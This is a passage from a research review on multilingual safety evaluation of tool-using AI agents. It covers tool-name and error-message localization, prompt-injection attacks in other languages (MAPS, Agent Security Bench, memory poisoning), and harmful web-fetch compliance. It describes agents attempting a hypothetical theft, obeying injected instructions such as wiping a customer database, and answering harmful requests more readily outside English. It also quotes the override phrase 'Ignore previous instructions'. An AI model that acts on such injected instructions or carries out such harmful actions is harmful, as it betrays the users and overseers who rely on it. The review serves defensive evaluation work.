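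A different problem with the finished model is that it often calls a tool even when none fits. It did so for 27 of 29 such requests in Tajik and 20 of 29 in English, up from 11 in English before training. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in English, where training on tool calls made models better at calling tools but worse at recognising when none fits. Training doesn't always have this effect. The Arabic datasets include tens of thousands of examples with no call, and adding them to the English data raised correct abstentions on Arabic requests for the eight new tools from 74 to 89 percent.

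Recognising that no tool fits is different from refusing a harmful request, which none of these teams tested. But a model that has learned to answer almost every message with a tool call may also refuse less often, so a developer who adapts a model to a new language should rerun the safety tests afterwards.

### Why fully localized tools may be unfamiliar

The table shows which parts of each tool were in the new language. For the Tajik project, it describes the test.

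| Project | Descriptions | Function names and fields | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | English | English | Chinese where reasonable |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Mainly English in the examples | English | Arabic, except identifiers |
| Chauhan and colleagues | English | English | Depends on the kind of value |
| Ionov and Malykh | Russian | English | Russian text, with some names accepted in both languages |
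| Saidzoda and colleagues | English | English | English |

A model trained on data like this will have seen names such as `transfer_money` alongside requests in many languages, but probably few names like `paise_bhejen`. Large AI companies don't publish their training data, and their models may have been trained on more translated names. Still, a safety test with fully localized tools may use a format the model has hardly seen. The model would then fail some tasks because it struggled with the format rather than because it refused.

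No one has trained a model on English tool names and then tested it on translated ones. The closest evidence comes from renaming tools within English. Lin and colleagues found that models did well on benchmarks whose names resembled those in their training data and worse on others. Lee and colleagues found that small models sometimes call a plausible tool that doesn't exist instead of one they were given. Giving the tools names that the model itself would choose reduced these errors by 80 percent.

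In the Hindi bank test, the model would make that mistake by calling `transfer_money` after the tool was renamed `paise_bhejen`. A tester can search the log for calls to nonexistent tools and count the harmful ones as attempts, even though the program rejected them.

Training a model how to write argument values can distort a comparison between its old and new versions, even if the tools stay in English. Suppose a developer trains the new version to keep names as the user wrote them. The old version sends the stolen money to "Asha", and the new one sends it to "आशा". A scorer that accepts only "Asha" would report fewer thefts, although the new version attempts just as many. Accepting both spellings, as the Russian benchmark does for some names, would prevent this false improvement.

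## Error messages and tool results in a different language

When the bank's program can't find a payee called "आशा", it returns an error message. The agent can then repeat the call, change an argument, call another tool, ask the user for help, or stop, and its choice can determine whether the test records a theft. No study seems to have isolated how the error message's language affects this choice. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that reworded English errors and from several that changed the language of other text a model reads.

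### What agents do after an error

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) stopped tasks from the Berkeley benchmark at a tool call, replaced the call with one that failed, and let the agent continue from the same point with different error texts. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 168 such scenarios. The table shows how often, in percent, the agents recovered and completed the step for five of the seven failure types.

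| Type of failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a specific next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 |

The error text mattered a great deal when the cause of the error was outside the agent's call. Agents told only that they had reached a rate limit nearly always stopped, while most of those that got the vaguer "Operation failed." tried again. The text made almost no difference when the mistake was in the call, because the agent could see what to fix.

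More capable models weren't more persistent. When the expired-login message also suggested a terminal command that the agents couldn't run, GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75 to 6 percent. In 48 of the 68 runs where it gave up, it left the repair to the user in its final message, although it had a login tool.

A value language mismatch is a mistake in the call, but the error's wording probably matters more here than these results might suggest. In Xu and Wu's missing-resource scenarios, the failed call had an obviously bad identifier, such as -999999. "आशा" is a sensible name in the wrong script, and it is exactly what the grandson typed, so the agent probably needs the message more to work out what to change.

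Translation can also remove useful details. If a translator turns "Call ticket_login first" into the Hindi for "Log in again first", the message no longer names the tool. A similar change in English, replacing a message that named the login tool with "Please re-authorize to continue", reduced recovery from missing permissions from 53 to 28 percent.

### How an error can hide an attempted theft

Suppose the agent calls `transfer_money` with "आशा", 50000 and "savings", and the program replies "No payee with that name". A scorer that checks only for a completed transfer would record the agent's possible next steps as follows.

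| Agent's next step | Result | What the scorer records |
|---|---|---|
| Calls again with "Asha" | The money moves | Theft |
| Repeats the same call | A second error | No theft |
| Asks the grandson how the bank spells the name | The test ends without an answer | No theft |
| Reports that it can't find Asha and stops | No money moves | No theft |

The agent tried to steal the money in every row. If the message had added "Payees are stored in Latin letters", the agent would probably have been more likely to try "Asha" and succeed. The test would then have recorded a theft even though the agent was no more willing to steal.

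A less helpful error message could change a score considerably. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 harmful requests, and its first call fails in 30 of them. If the message cut the model's recovery rate from 80 to 40 percent, it would complete 42 requests instead of 54, with no change in refusals.

An agent may also stop after an error because it has reconsidered the request. Its final message often shows whether it stopped because of the error ("I can't find Asha") or because it reconsidered ("I won't do this without your grandmother's consent"). Stock replies such as "More information is needed" are harder to classify. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of the 2025 international test, mentions a model that sometimes gave such replies, especially in tasks with planted instructions.

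### Separating the languages of the instruction, text and answer

In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the languages of the instruction, the text the model reads and the answer it must write. In an agent, these correspond roughly to the user's request, the tool result and the final reply.

Their benchmark presents each of 90 items in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, which makes 2,430 questions for each model. There are three types of item. In one, the model must recognise a writer's real opinion behind misleading wording. In another, it must find the final value, such as a seminar's new room, after several corrections. In the third, it must describe a change without leaving in words from another language.

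The 20 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Max and some small Llama models. An answer counted as successful only if it had the right meaning, used the right language and followed the required format. The table gives the average percentages.

| Which language differs from the other two | Successful | Right meaning | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
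| Text | 74.6 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Answer | 69.4 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| All three differ | 70.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 |

The language of the answer affected success the most. Models succeeded 82 percent of the time when they had to answer in English and 71 percent when they had to answer in Spanish or Chinese. Changing the language of the text changed the average by only 3 points, and changing the language of the instruction changed it by 2. Overall, models did slightly worse with English text than with Spanish or Chinese text, so the lower success rates came mainly from mixing languages.

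An English tool result in an otherwise Chinese conversation is most like the row in which only the text differs. Success there was about 8 points lower than with no mismatch. The share of answers with the right meaning fell by 3 points and the share in the right language fell by 6, so the models mostly understood the foreign text, but its language affected their answers. Some of those failures would hardly matter to a user, such as when the scorer rejected "Room 327" in a Chinese answer because "Room" is English. If the agent's system prompt is also in English, the situation is closer to the row in which only the answer differs.

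The ranking of the three roles seems fairly reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the meaning of two types of answer. When Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead, the answer's language still mattered most, though the difference shrank from 11 to 9 points. The Spanish results are less certain because a model and a translation program produced the Spanish text and no native speaker checked it.

The benchmark's findings apply best to simple reading of tool results. Finding the final value after several corrections is much like finding a payee's name in a bank record, and models got the right value 94 percent of the time across the 27 combinations, 24 of which mix languages. But the benchmark has no tools and only one turn, so it doesn't test whether a model that reads "No payee with that name" in a Hindi conversation will try again with the name written in a different script.

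### Tool results in longer tasks

In a later experiment with harmful web searches, translating only the retrieved pages didn't consistently raise harm. For ordinary customer-service tasks, the closest evidence is from *SEATauBench*. Only its fullest version translates tool results, and that version also translates the tool descriptions, company policies and database.

With everything translated, 92–98 percent of the agents' turns were in the expected language, compared with 75–82 percent when only the conversation was translated. However, the agents completed 51 percent of their tasks, down from 61 percent. Tool results in English may help an agent complete a task but make it less likely to answer the user in the expected language. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the tool results, and the simulated users also drifted into other languages more often when only the conversation was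 translated.

The choice of model may affect whether an agent switches to English after an English tool result. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested what happens when users switch to English partway through a conversation in another language. GPT-5 answered in English more than 95 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8 percent of the time. This is only a hint, because models may treat tool results differently from user messages.

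Translated results can also contradict each other. In *SEATauBench*, 2,849 of 14,890 items in customers' orders (19 percent) had a different translated name from the same product in the shop's catalogue. An agent that compared the two names could conclude that the product didn't exist. The team corrected the names later, but its published scores come from the uncorrected version. But the mismatches probably weren't the main reason for the low scores. Vietnamese had the most mismatches and Filipino the fewest, yet Qwen3 235B completed slightly more of the shop tasks in Vietnamese (29 percent) than in Filipino (26 percent).

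### Planted instructions in another language

In tests with planted instructions, the tester can translate the instruction, the text around it, or both. The few experiments on this suggest that the choices have different effects.

Translating only the planted instruction often weakens it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested planted instructions meant to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a passport number. Translation into German, Spanish, French or Chinese lowered the success rate of 74 percent of them, though some weak ones became more effective, particularly in Chinese. An automated search had developed the instructions in English, so translation may have removed wording that made the strong ones especially effective in English. An attacker who ran the search in Chinese might do better.

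Translating only the text around an attack instruction gives little protection. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers kept the instruction in English and translated the surrounding document into 20 languages. Against six undefended models, the stronger of two attacks succeeded in 66 to 99.5 percent of cases, and the weaker one in 0 to 77 percent.

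The user's language may matter as well. Models should prioritize developer and user instructions over text in a tool result. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that, among mixed-language pairs, models followed the higher-priority instruction most often when it was in English and the competing one was in Hindi, and least often when the languages were reversed. A tester who translates the request into Hindi but leaves the planted instruction in English may therefore make the attack stronger than in the original test. However, these results are averages that also include conflicts between developer and user instructions, which were harder for models than conflicts with tool results.

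In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, Madhusudhanan (2026) translated the whole prompt. The Indian model Sarvam-105B followed planted instructions in 5 of 16 English runs, 1 of 16 Tamil runs and 5 of 15 runs in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. The runs cover only eight scenarios, each tried with and without reasoning, and Madhusudhanan warns against using them to compare languages.

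A low success rate can also mean that the agent didn't recognise the planted text as an instruction, as the Canadian team suspected in Farsi. Evidence from Chinese makes this less likely for at least one model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a Chinese copy of AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions, made by Dong, Liu and colleagues. They trained a simple detector on Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the English tasks. On the Chinese tasks, the detector separated tool results with planted instructions from clean ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model evidently represents such instructions similarly in both languages, but this doesn't mean it resists them equally well.

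New benchmarks still leave the problem aside. *INFUSE* (2026), published in October with 56 attacks, is entirely in English.

### Choosing the language of errors

The main argument for leaving error messages in English is realism. Many tools are thin layers over existing web services and may pass on those services' messages. Xu and Wu cite a study of 116 official MCP servers in which 92 percent wrapped an API in this way. A Hindi-speaking customer's agent may therefore get English errors from a payment service even if the bank's own text is in Hindi. Scorers that search for the English wording of an error also keep working.

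Agents may also work more easily in English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that agents with a translation tool used it more than any other tool in every benchmark adapted for the study, and that they planned in English.

Localized errors make sense when the real software returns them. If a bank's staff work in Hindi, its software might return "खाता बंद है" (the account is closed). A test with only English errors wouldn't show whether the agent misreads this message. The agent also has to explain the problem to its user, which may be easier if it doesn't need to translate the message first.

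A tester can avoid part of the conflict by giving each error both a fixed code and a message. A standard format for web errors already separates the two. The program and scorer could check for `PAYEE_NOT_FOUND` while the agent reads a Hindi explanation. The English words in the code may help an agent that sees it, so a test of how well agents understand Hindi errors should hide the code. Any tool names, argument fields or accepted values inside the message should exactly match what the program accepts.

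Xu and Wu's method would make it fairly easy to measure the effect of the error's language. A tester could save the state of the Hindi conversation after the failed transfer, then continue it once with an English error and once with a Hindi one. A third run with a reworded English error would show how much of any difference came from wording alone.

### What to log

Whichever language the tester chooses, the log needs enough detail to distinguish a blocked attempt from a refusal.

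| What to log | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Every call and its arguments, including rejected calls | The attempted transfer to "आशा" |
| The exact error or result that the model received | A missing tool name, or a planted instruction that never arrived |
| The next step after each error | Whether the agent retried, changed something, asked or stopped |
| The final message and its language | Why the agent stopped, and whether the user could read the explanation |

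The tester also needs to plan for agents that ask questions. If the agent asks how the bank spells the payee's name, a fixed reply of "Asha" would let the attempt continue. The same reply should be available in the English runs.

Translation faults need their own label, and *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, records them separately from the agent's errors. Its label for language-related tool errors is less useful here because it covers both an agent misreading an English result and an agent sending a value in the wrong language.

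Reporting two harm scores would reveal blocked attempts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) does this for planted instructions in AgentDojo. Its strict score counts only harmful actions completed with the right arguments, while its relaxed score also counts attempts with wrong or missing arguments. If the gap between the two scores is much wider in Hindi than in English, some of the model's apparent safety in Hindi comes from failed tool calls.

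## MAPS: translating the task and leaving the tools in English

A tester who keeps the tools, their results and their error messages in English has far fewer strings to match. *MAPS*, a set of benchmarks from Fujitsu Research and Cohere, takes this approach. Hofman, Rachmil and colleagues (2025) published the first version in May 2025 with English and ten other languages, and Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2026) added Chinese in a revised version. When GPT-5 mini ran the agents in the security test, attacks succeeded more often in all eleven other languages than in English. But every non-English prompt in MAPS mixes two languages, so the cause could be the user's language or the mixture.

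### What changes and what stays in English

MAPS takes 805 tasks from four English benchmarks: 165 research questions from GAIA, 100 software bugs from SWE-Bench, 140 hard problems from MATH and 400 attacks from the Agent Security Bench. Each benchmark has its own agent, whose model, system prompt and tools are the same in every run. Only the language of the task changes. The system prompt and tools stay in English, as do most of the documents and code that the agent works on.

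The translation pipeline starts with a draft from Google Translate, masking code, web addresses and equations so they stay unchanged. A language model, mainly Cohere's Command A, then checks whether the draft keeps the meaning. If not, the model translates the task from scratch. Otherwise it polishes the draft, and a second check looks for invented or missing content and for cases where the model answered the question instead of translating it. If the polished text fails that check, the pipeline uses Google's draft.

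Native speakers then rated 2,200 translations, a quarter of the total. They judged 94.2 percent "answerable", meaning that no major translation mistake would stop someone from answering the original question. Hofman and colleagues planted errors to check that the raters were paying attention, and the raters reliably caught them. However, the rating sheet showed only the English and translated versions of each task, not the expected answer, so raters could easily miss a mistranslated answer.

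### The Multilingual Effect

Hofman and colleagues summarise each benchmark with a number called the Multilingual Effect, which is the English score minus the average score in the 11 other languages:

*E* = *M*(English) − [*M*(Arabic) + *M*(Chinese) + … + *M*(Spanish)] / 11

Here *M* is whatever the benchmark measures, which in the security test is the percentage of attacks that succeed. With GPT-5 mini, 32.7% of attacks succeeded in English and an average of 47.3% succeeded in the other 11 languages, so the Multilingual Effect is 32.7 − 47.3 = −14.6 points. The effect is negative because attacks succeeded more often in the other languages. When *M* is accuracy, a positive effect is the bad result. The first version of MAPS subtracted in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed.

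The table shows all four benchmarks, in percent, with GPT-5 mini as the model for every agent.

| Benchmark | Measure | English | Average of the others | Multilingual Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Correct answers | 55.3 | 46.2 | 9.1 |
| MATH | Correct answers | 82 | 81.1 | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench | Bugs fixed | 32 | 31.7 | 0.3 |
| Agent Security Bench | Successful attacks | 32.7 | 47.3 | −14.6 |

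Maths and coding scores barely changed, probably because much of those prompts is equations and code, which are the same in every language. Hofman and colleagues report that the effect grows with the share of translated text. That is plausible, but four benchmarks with such different tasks can't establish it.

Translation errors may account for much of the GAIA gap. In *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026), linguists corrected MAPS's GAIA tasks in five languages and changed at least 81 percent of the tasks in each. In one Arabic task, the translation had turned the expected answer, "CUB" (the Olympic code for Cuba), into the word for a lion cub. After the corrections, three recent models scored 10.9 to 32.7 points higher, and their average gap with English shrank from 34 points to 13. Some of that improvement may come from easier tasks, since the linguists also moved some questions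 to local settings, such as by replacing American highways with Korean ones.

Mistranslated answers probably affected MAPS's own GAIA scores less. At least in the first version, an answer counted as correct if it matched either the English or the translated reference, so an agent that replied "CUB" still got credit.

Repeated runs can help find translation errors, because a faulty translation tends to make an agent fail every time. Caciolai and colleagues examined tasks that an agent had solved in English but failed in another language. Translation caused 59 percent of the failures on tasks the agent failed in every run in the other language, but only 12 percent on tasks it solved in some runs. Hofman and colleagues ran each task three times in their main experiments, which would allow the same comparison.

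### What the security test attacks

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has ten agents with jobs such as system administrator and financial analyst, each with five ordinary tasks. The attacker adds a tool to the agent's list and inserts an instruction to use it. This instruction is part of the user's message in a direct injection and part of a tool's result in an indirect one. For example, a user asks the system administrator agent to patch outdated software, and the injected instruction is to delete the customer database with a tool called DataWiping.

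The first version of MAPS used both direct and indirect injections, while the revised version uses the looser term "synthetic adversarial tool-use". Most of the attacks were probably direct, because about 50 percent of them worked on Qwen2 7B. Zhang and colleagues found that, in English, 55 percent of direct injections worked on the same model, compared with 9 percent of indirect ones.

Hofman and colleagues also leave it unclear how much of the attack text they translated. They list adversarial prompts among the things they preserved exactly, but the first version describes direct translations of English attack prompts getting past the agents' safeguards. Perhaps they translated the harmful instruction and left standard phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" in English, in which case even the user's message was in two languages.

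### How it scores attacks and refusals

An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. The tools in the Agent Security Bench have names and descriptions but take no arguments, so an agent can't fail by writing "आशा" instead of "Asha". This removes one of the main ways translation can hide a harmful attempt.

To count refusals, Zhang and colleagues have the agent's own model read each response and judge whether it complied. They instruct the model not to count a failed attempt as a refusal. Hofman and colleagues include refusal rates in their description of the benchmark, but their results for each language cover only successful attacks.

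Neither rate can be calculated from the other. In the original English test of direct injections, Qwen2 7B called the attacker's tool in 55.2 percent of cases and refused in 7.7 percent. In at least 37 percent, it did neither, perhaps because it ignored the injected instruction or failed to carry it out. If attacks succeed more often in Hindi, the agent may be refusing less or ignoring fewer injected instructions.

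Some of the attacks are also fairly harmless. One asks the agent to correct discrepancies in a company's financial statements, and obeying that request is hardly a safety failure when it comes in the user's own message. Zhang and colleagues label each attack as aggressive or non-aggressive, so a tester could check whether the additional attacks that succeed in other languages are aggressive ones.

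### Attack success by language

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs, apparently with Qwen2, the model used in the first version. It has no figure for Chinese.

| Language | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2 7B | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | 48.2 | 53.4 ± 0.2 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 44.7 | – |
| Portuguese | 57.0 | 63.8 | 65.3 ± 0.5 |
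| Japanese | 56.0 | 48.9 | 49.0 ± 0.7 |
| Hindi | 55.0 | 63.3 | 61.6 ± 0.2 |
| Korean | 53.0 | 57.0 | 58.9 ± 0.1 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 ± 0.5 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| German | 40.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 ± 0.4 |
| Russian | 39.5 | 61.5 | 64.1 ± 0.5 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 59.2 | 61.1 ± 0.8 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 57.6 | 60.2 ± 1.0 |

The spread over three runs is tiny, but it measures only the variation from rerunning the same prompts. The two sets of Qwen2 results differ by five points in English, far more than the standard deviation of 0.2 would suggest. The conclusion for Arabic and Japanese depends on which set is used, because attacks succeed slightly more often than in English in one set and less often in the other.

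For GPT-5 mini, every rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 400 (131 in English and 235 in Chinese), so these figures probably come from a single run. With 400 attacks, a gap of less than about seven points between two languages could be chance. The gaps between English and each of Spanish, Italian and Russian are that small. The overall increase is very unlikely to be chance, since all 11 other languages had higher rates than English, five of them by at least 20 points.

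The differences between languages are hard to explain. The rate was 57.0 percent in Portuguese and 39.2 percent in Spanish, even though the two languages are closely related. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the reason, because raters found that all of the Portuguese security tasks they checked were answerable, as were 97 percent of the Spanish ones.

Capability failures are also unlikely to explain the increase, since they should lower the attack rate, as they probably did in Farsi in the international test. In the original benchmark, direct injections worked 25 percent of the time on Llama 3 8B and 86 percent of the time on the larger 70B version.

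### Why keep the tools in English

Only the task changes between languages, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the translated task. This design avoids the mismatched names and possibly uneven localization of the international test.

The arrangement also resembles many real products. A company might serve customers in India, Brazil and Japan with an agent that uses one set of English tools. If the agent is easier to attack in Hindi, the company has a problem whether the cause is Hindi itself or the combination of Hindi and English.

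The right fix depends on the cause. If the model is less cautious in Hindi, it probably needs safety training in Hindi, but if the mix of Hindi requests and English tools confuses it, translating the tool descriptions might be enough. A tester also needs to distinguish between these causes to say that a model is less safe in Hindi, and not just when Hindi requests are combined with English tools.

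### Whether mixing languages causes the gap

The revised version of MAPS doesn't test the effect of translating the tools, because it leaves them in English. Its closest experiment tests translating the tasks back into English. In one condition, the agent decides whether to translate the task, and in the other, the task is always translated before the agent's model sees it. The table shows how many points worse the average of the other languages was than English.

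| Condition | Security | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original translated task | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Agent decides whether to translate | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| Always translated into English | 7.7 | 5.0 |

Always translating the task into English roughly halves the security gap. But this removes both the foreign language and the mix of languages, so either could have caused the part of the gap that disappears.

The whole prompt is in English in this condition, so the remaining 7.7 points can't come from the mixture. Hofman and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining gap reflects how the model handles other languages, but here it doesn't have to respond to any. A simpler explanation is that translating the text twice changed its wording. For instance, an injected instruction might become milder or look less like a typical attack.

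The effect of translating back into English also varies greatly by language. The attack rate for Portuguese fell from 57.0 to 30.5 percent, slightly below the English rate. Translation errors therefore probably explain little of the original Portuguese gap, which leaves the language itself or the mixture of Portuguese and English as possible causes. For Hebrew, the rate rose from 40.5 to 48.0 percent.

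Other results suggest that mixing languages isn't always harmful. SWE-Bench scores hardly changed when prompts combined, for example, a Hindi bug report with English code, though the code may contain most of what the agent needs. Qwen2 was slightly harder to attack in Chinese than in English, even though its prompts contained the same English tools as GPT-5 mini's. Hofman and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2's strong training in Chinese. If they are right, a model's training in a language can outweigh any harm from mixing.

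Caciolai and colleagues went further than MAPS by also translating the data agents work with, such as emails and calendar entries, while leaving identifiers and timestamps unchanged. Even with this data translated, the success rates of the seven agents they tested were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in other languages than in English. For Claude Opus 4.7, they attribute only about 35 percent of the gap to translation errors and 10 percent to grading errors. But they didn't run the same tasks with English data, so their results don't show whether translating the data helped.

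A direct test would pair the Hindi tasks with Hindi tool descriptions, as a later experiment with harmful web searches does for refusals. A second test would run the English tasks with Hindi descriptions. If mixing languages makes agents easier to attack, the attack rate should rise in this second test too.

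## Harmful web-retrieval requests with English and localized tool descriptions

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested how translating the system prompt and tool descriptions into the user's language affects an agent that can fetch web pages. With the translated text, four commercial models fetched pages for more harmful requests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if mixing languages made agents less safe. It seems to be the only direct test of how localized descriptions affect refusals, but the paper covers it in half a page of an appendix and leaves out important details.

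### One tool and two chances to refuse

The agent has one tool, `fetch_url`, which takes one argument, `url`. In each task, the user gives a web address and asks for help with something harmful based on that page. The agent can refuse immediately or after fetching and reading the page. The researchers saved the pages beforehand, so every model gets the same text.

The pages come from HarmURLBench, which Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy introduced in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026). They took an existing set of harmful requests, searched for real pages on the same topics, and had GPT-4 rate each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly helps with it). The language experiments use only pages rated 5, one for each of 296 requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, even pages that argued against the request raised harmful compliance by an average of 25 percent compared with no page.

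A web address is the same in every language, so translation can't cause a value language mismatch here. If a call is otherwise valid but its address is unreadable, the researchers' code fetches the right page anyway. This removes most of the ways a failed tool call could hide a harmful attempt, though a call the software can't parse at all counts as no call.

The study reports two rates. The harmful-request call rate, which Nawal and colleagues call "admission", is the share of harmful requests for which the model calls the tool. The harm rate is the share of answers after a call that GPT-4o, acting as judge, scores at 3 or more on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Multiplying them gives the share of requests that end in a harmful answer based on a fetched page:

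harmful share = call rate × harm rate

For Claude Sonnet 4, this was about 11 percent in English (49.2% × 21.4%) and about 61 percent in Igbo (79.3% × 76.5%).

### More calls with an English interface

In the main experiment, the researchers translated the requests into six languages and left the system prompt, tool definition and pages in English. The average call rate across ten models rose from 46.9 percent in English to 67.4 percent in the other languages. The table shows both rates, in percent, for three groups of models. "Lower-resource" means the four languages with little text on the web: Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

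| Models | Rate | English | Chinese and Hindi | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3–14B) | Call | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
| | Harm | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Two larger open models (27–31B) | Call | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| | Harm | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Four closed models | Call | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 |
| | Harm | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

Every model called the tool more often, on average, outside English. But the small rise for closed models in Chinese and Hindi comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 46 percent in English to about 65 percent. The other three (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) averaged about 37 percent in all three languages. However, they gave harmful answers after the call more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

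Among requests that a closed model fetched a page for in both English and another language, the harm rate was still 19 to 39 points higher outside English, depending on the language. So that second increase isn't just a result of models accepting different requests in different languages.

The set includes 80 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and models fetched the page for 88 percent of these even in English. Without them, the closed models' call rate is 24.9 percent in English, 26.6 percent in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.2 percent in the lower-resource languages. Removing these requests therefore nearly eliminates the increase over English in Chinese and Hindi, but the increase in the lower-resource languages has little to do with copyright.

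Poor translation explains only a little of the increase over English. For Igbo, the worst case, three judge models agreed that 202 of the 296 translations kept the meaning and the harmful intent. The average increase was 23.3 points on those 202, compared with 27.5 on the full set.

### Whether models simply call the tool more

A model might fetch more pages for any request that isn't in English. Nawal and colleagues checked this with a benign control that uses the same addresses and pages but asks only for a summary. The table gives the call rates in percent.

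| Models | Request | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Harmful | 39.1 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| Closed | Benign | 95.5 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Small open | Harmful | 61.7 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| Small open | Benign | 97.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 |

Tool calls for benign requests stayed flat or fell slightly, while tool calls for harmful ones rose. Nawal and colleagues conclude that models became worse at telling the two apart. This is probably right, but the benign requests are a weaker control than they look. Models already fetched the page for more than 95 percent of them in English, so a general tendency to call tools more often would have been almost impossible to detect. A better control would use harmless questions that a model could also answer from memory, so that it calls the tool perhaps half the time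 in English.

A similar pattern exists without tools. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages while still answering harmless ones.

In Igbo, the small models fetched the page for 92 percent of harmful requests and 94 percent of benign ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When asked to summarise each harmful Igbo request in English, the same models got the goal right in only 10 percent of the summaries. An agent can open the link in a request without understanding the request, so capability failures, which usually make an agent look safer, can make it look more dangerous at this first step.

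This explanation fits the closed models much less well. They identified the goal of 95 percent of the Lao requests, yet their call rate was 37 percentage points higher in Lao than in English. Part of that increase comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which called the tool for 39.5 percent of requests in English and for all of them in Lao and Haitian Creole. The researchers used a different translation model for those two languages, and since the rate rose to exactly 100 percent in both, it is worth checking whether anything else in the set-up changed.

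Each of the four closed models also called the tool more often in all six other languages than in English when the user told the agent to consult the web but left it to come up with the address. The average call rate was 14.9 percent in English and ranged from 23.9 percent (Hindi) to 57.9 percent (Igbo) in the other languages.

The model must have some idea of what the user wants here, because it has to choose a page. GPT-4.1 judged that, of the 4,047 addresses the models wrote, 97 percent of the English ones served the harmful task, compared with 73 to 93 percent in the other languages. The share of requests that led to at least one such call was 14.8 percent in English and 22.2 to 46.0 percent in the other languages, so misunderstanding accounts for some but not most of the extra calls.

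### Translating the system prompt and tool descriptions

All these results come from prompts that mix languages, such as a Hindi request with everything else in English. To test whether the mixture caused them, the researchers translated the system prompt and tool descriptions into the language of the request. This setup combines localized descriptions with a localized system prompt. The function name, argument field, address, page and model settings stayed the same. The table shows the four closed models' call rates on harmful requests, in percent.

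| Request language | English interface | Localized interface | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.7 | 47.5 | +5.8 (2.1 to 9.6) |
| Hindi | 26.7 | 37.9 | +11.2 (7.1 to 15.8) |
| Igbo | 52.7 | 64.9 | +12.1 (7.6 to 16.4) |
| Swahili | 41.7 | 52.9 | +11.2 (6.7 to 15.8) |

Translating the interface raised the call rate for harmful requests in all four languages, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the increases. If an English interface had confused models into fetching pages for harmful Hindi requests, a Hindi interface should have lowered the call rate towards the English level.

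Easier tool use probably doesn't explain this either. Models in the Saudi benchmark usually called tools less accurately with Arabic definitions, and any unreadable calls here would have lowered the count. The tool is also very simple.

The result is evidence against the view that mixing languages explains why agents are less safe outside English, but it doesn't show that mixing has no effect. Translating the interface removes the mixture, but it also puts the developer's instructions into a language in which the model may follow them less carefully. The 11-point rise in the call rate seen in Hindi could, for example, combine a 5-point drop from the first change with a 16-point rise from the second.

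### The safety instruction in the system prompt

The second of those changes could well be the cause, because the system prompt ends by telling the model to check that a request is "appropriate and safe to proceed" before using the tool. The researchers translated this instruction along with everything else, so the models may have called the tool more because the instruction was less effective in Hindi or Igbo, and the tool descriptions may have made no difference.

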